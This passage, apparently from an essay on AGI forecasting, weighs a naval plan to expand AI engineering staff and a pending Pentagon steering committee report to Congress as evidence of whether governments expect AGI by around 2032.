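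Some plans even suggest that policymakers don't expect AGI soon. The naval strategy aims to double the number of qualified data and AI engineers by the end of the 2029 fiscal year. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers was earlier, in mid-2028. A navy that shared his forecast might still want more engineers to supervise the AI, but it would probably explain why it needed them.

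This is moderate evidence that AGI by 2032 has not become a working assumption across these governments. It is much weaker evidence of what individual officials believe. A finance minister may privately expect AGI and still see no gain in telling voters that their jobs could disappear. Officials may also have made plans in secret, though a plan to change taxes would be harder to hide than a military one.

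The steering committee's findings should soon provide a better test. The Deputy Secretary of Defense must report them to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The report would add little if it only repeated the statute's phrases about "multiple time horizons". A date for AGI, together with a request for money that the Pentagon would otherwise spend on ships or aircraft, would be the clearest sign so far that the department itself expects AGI.
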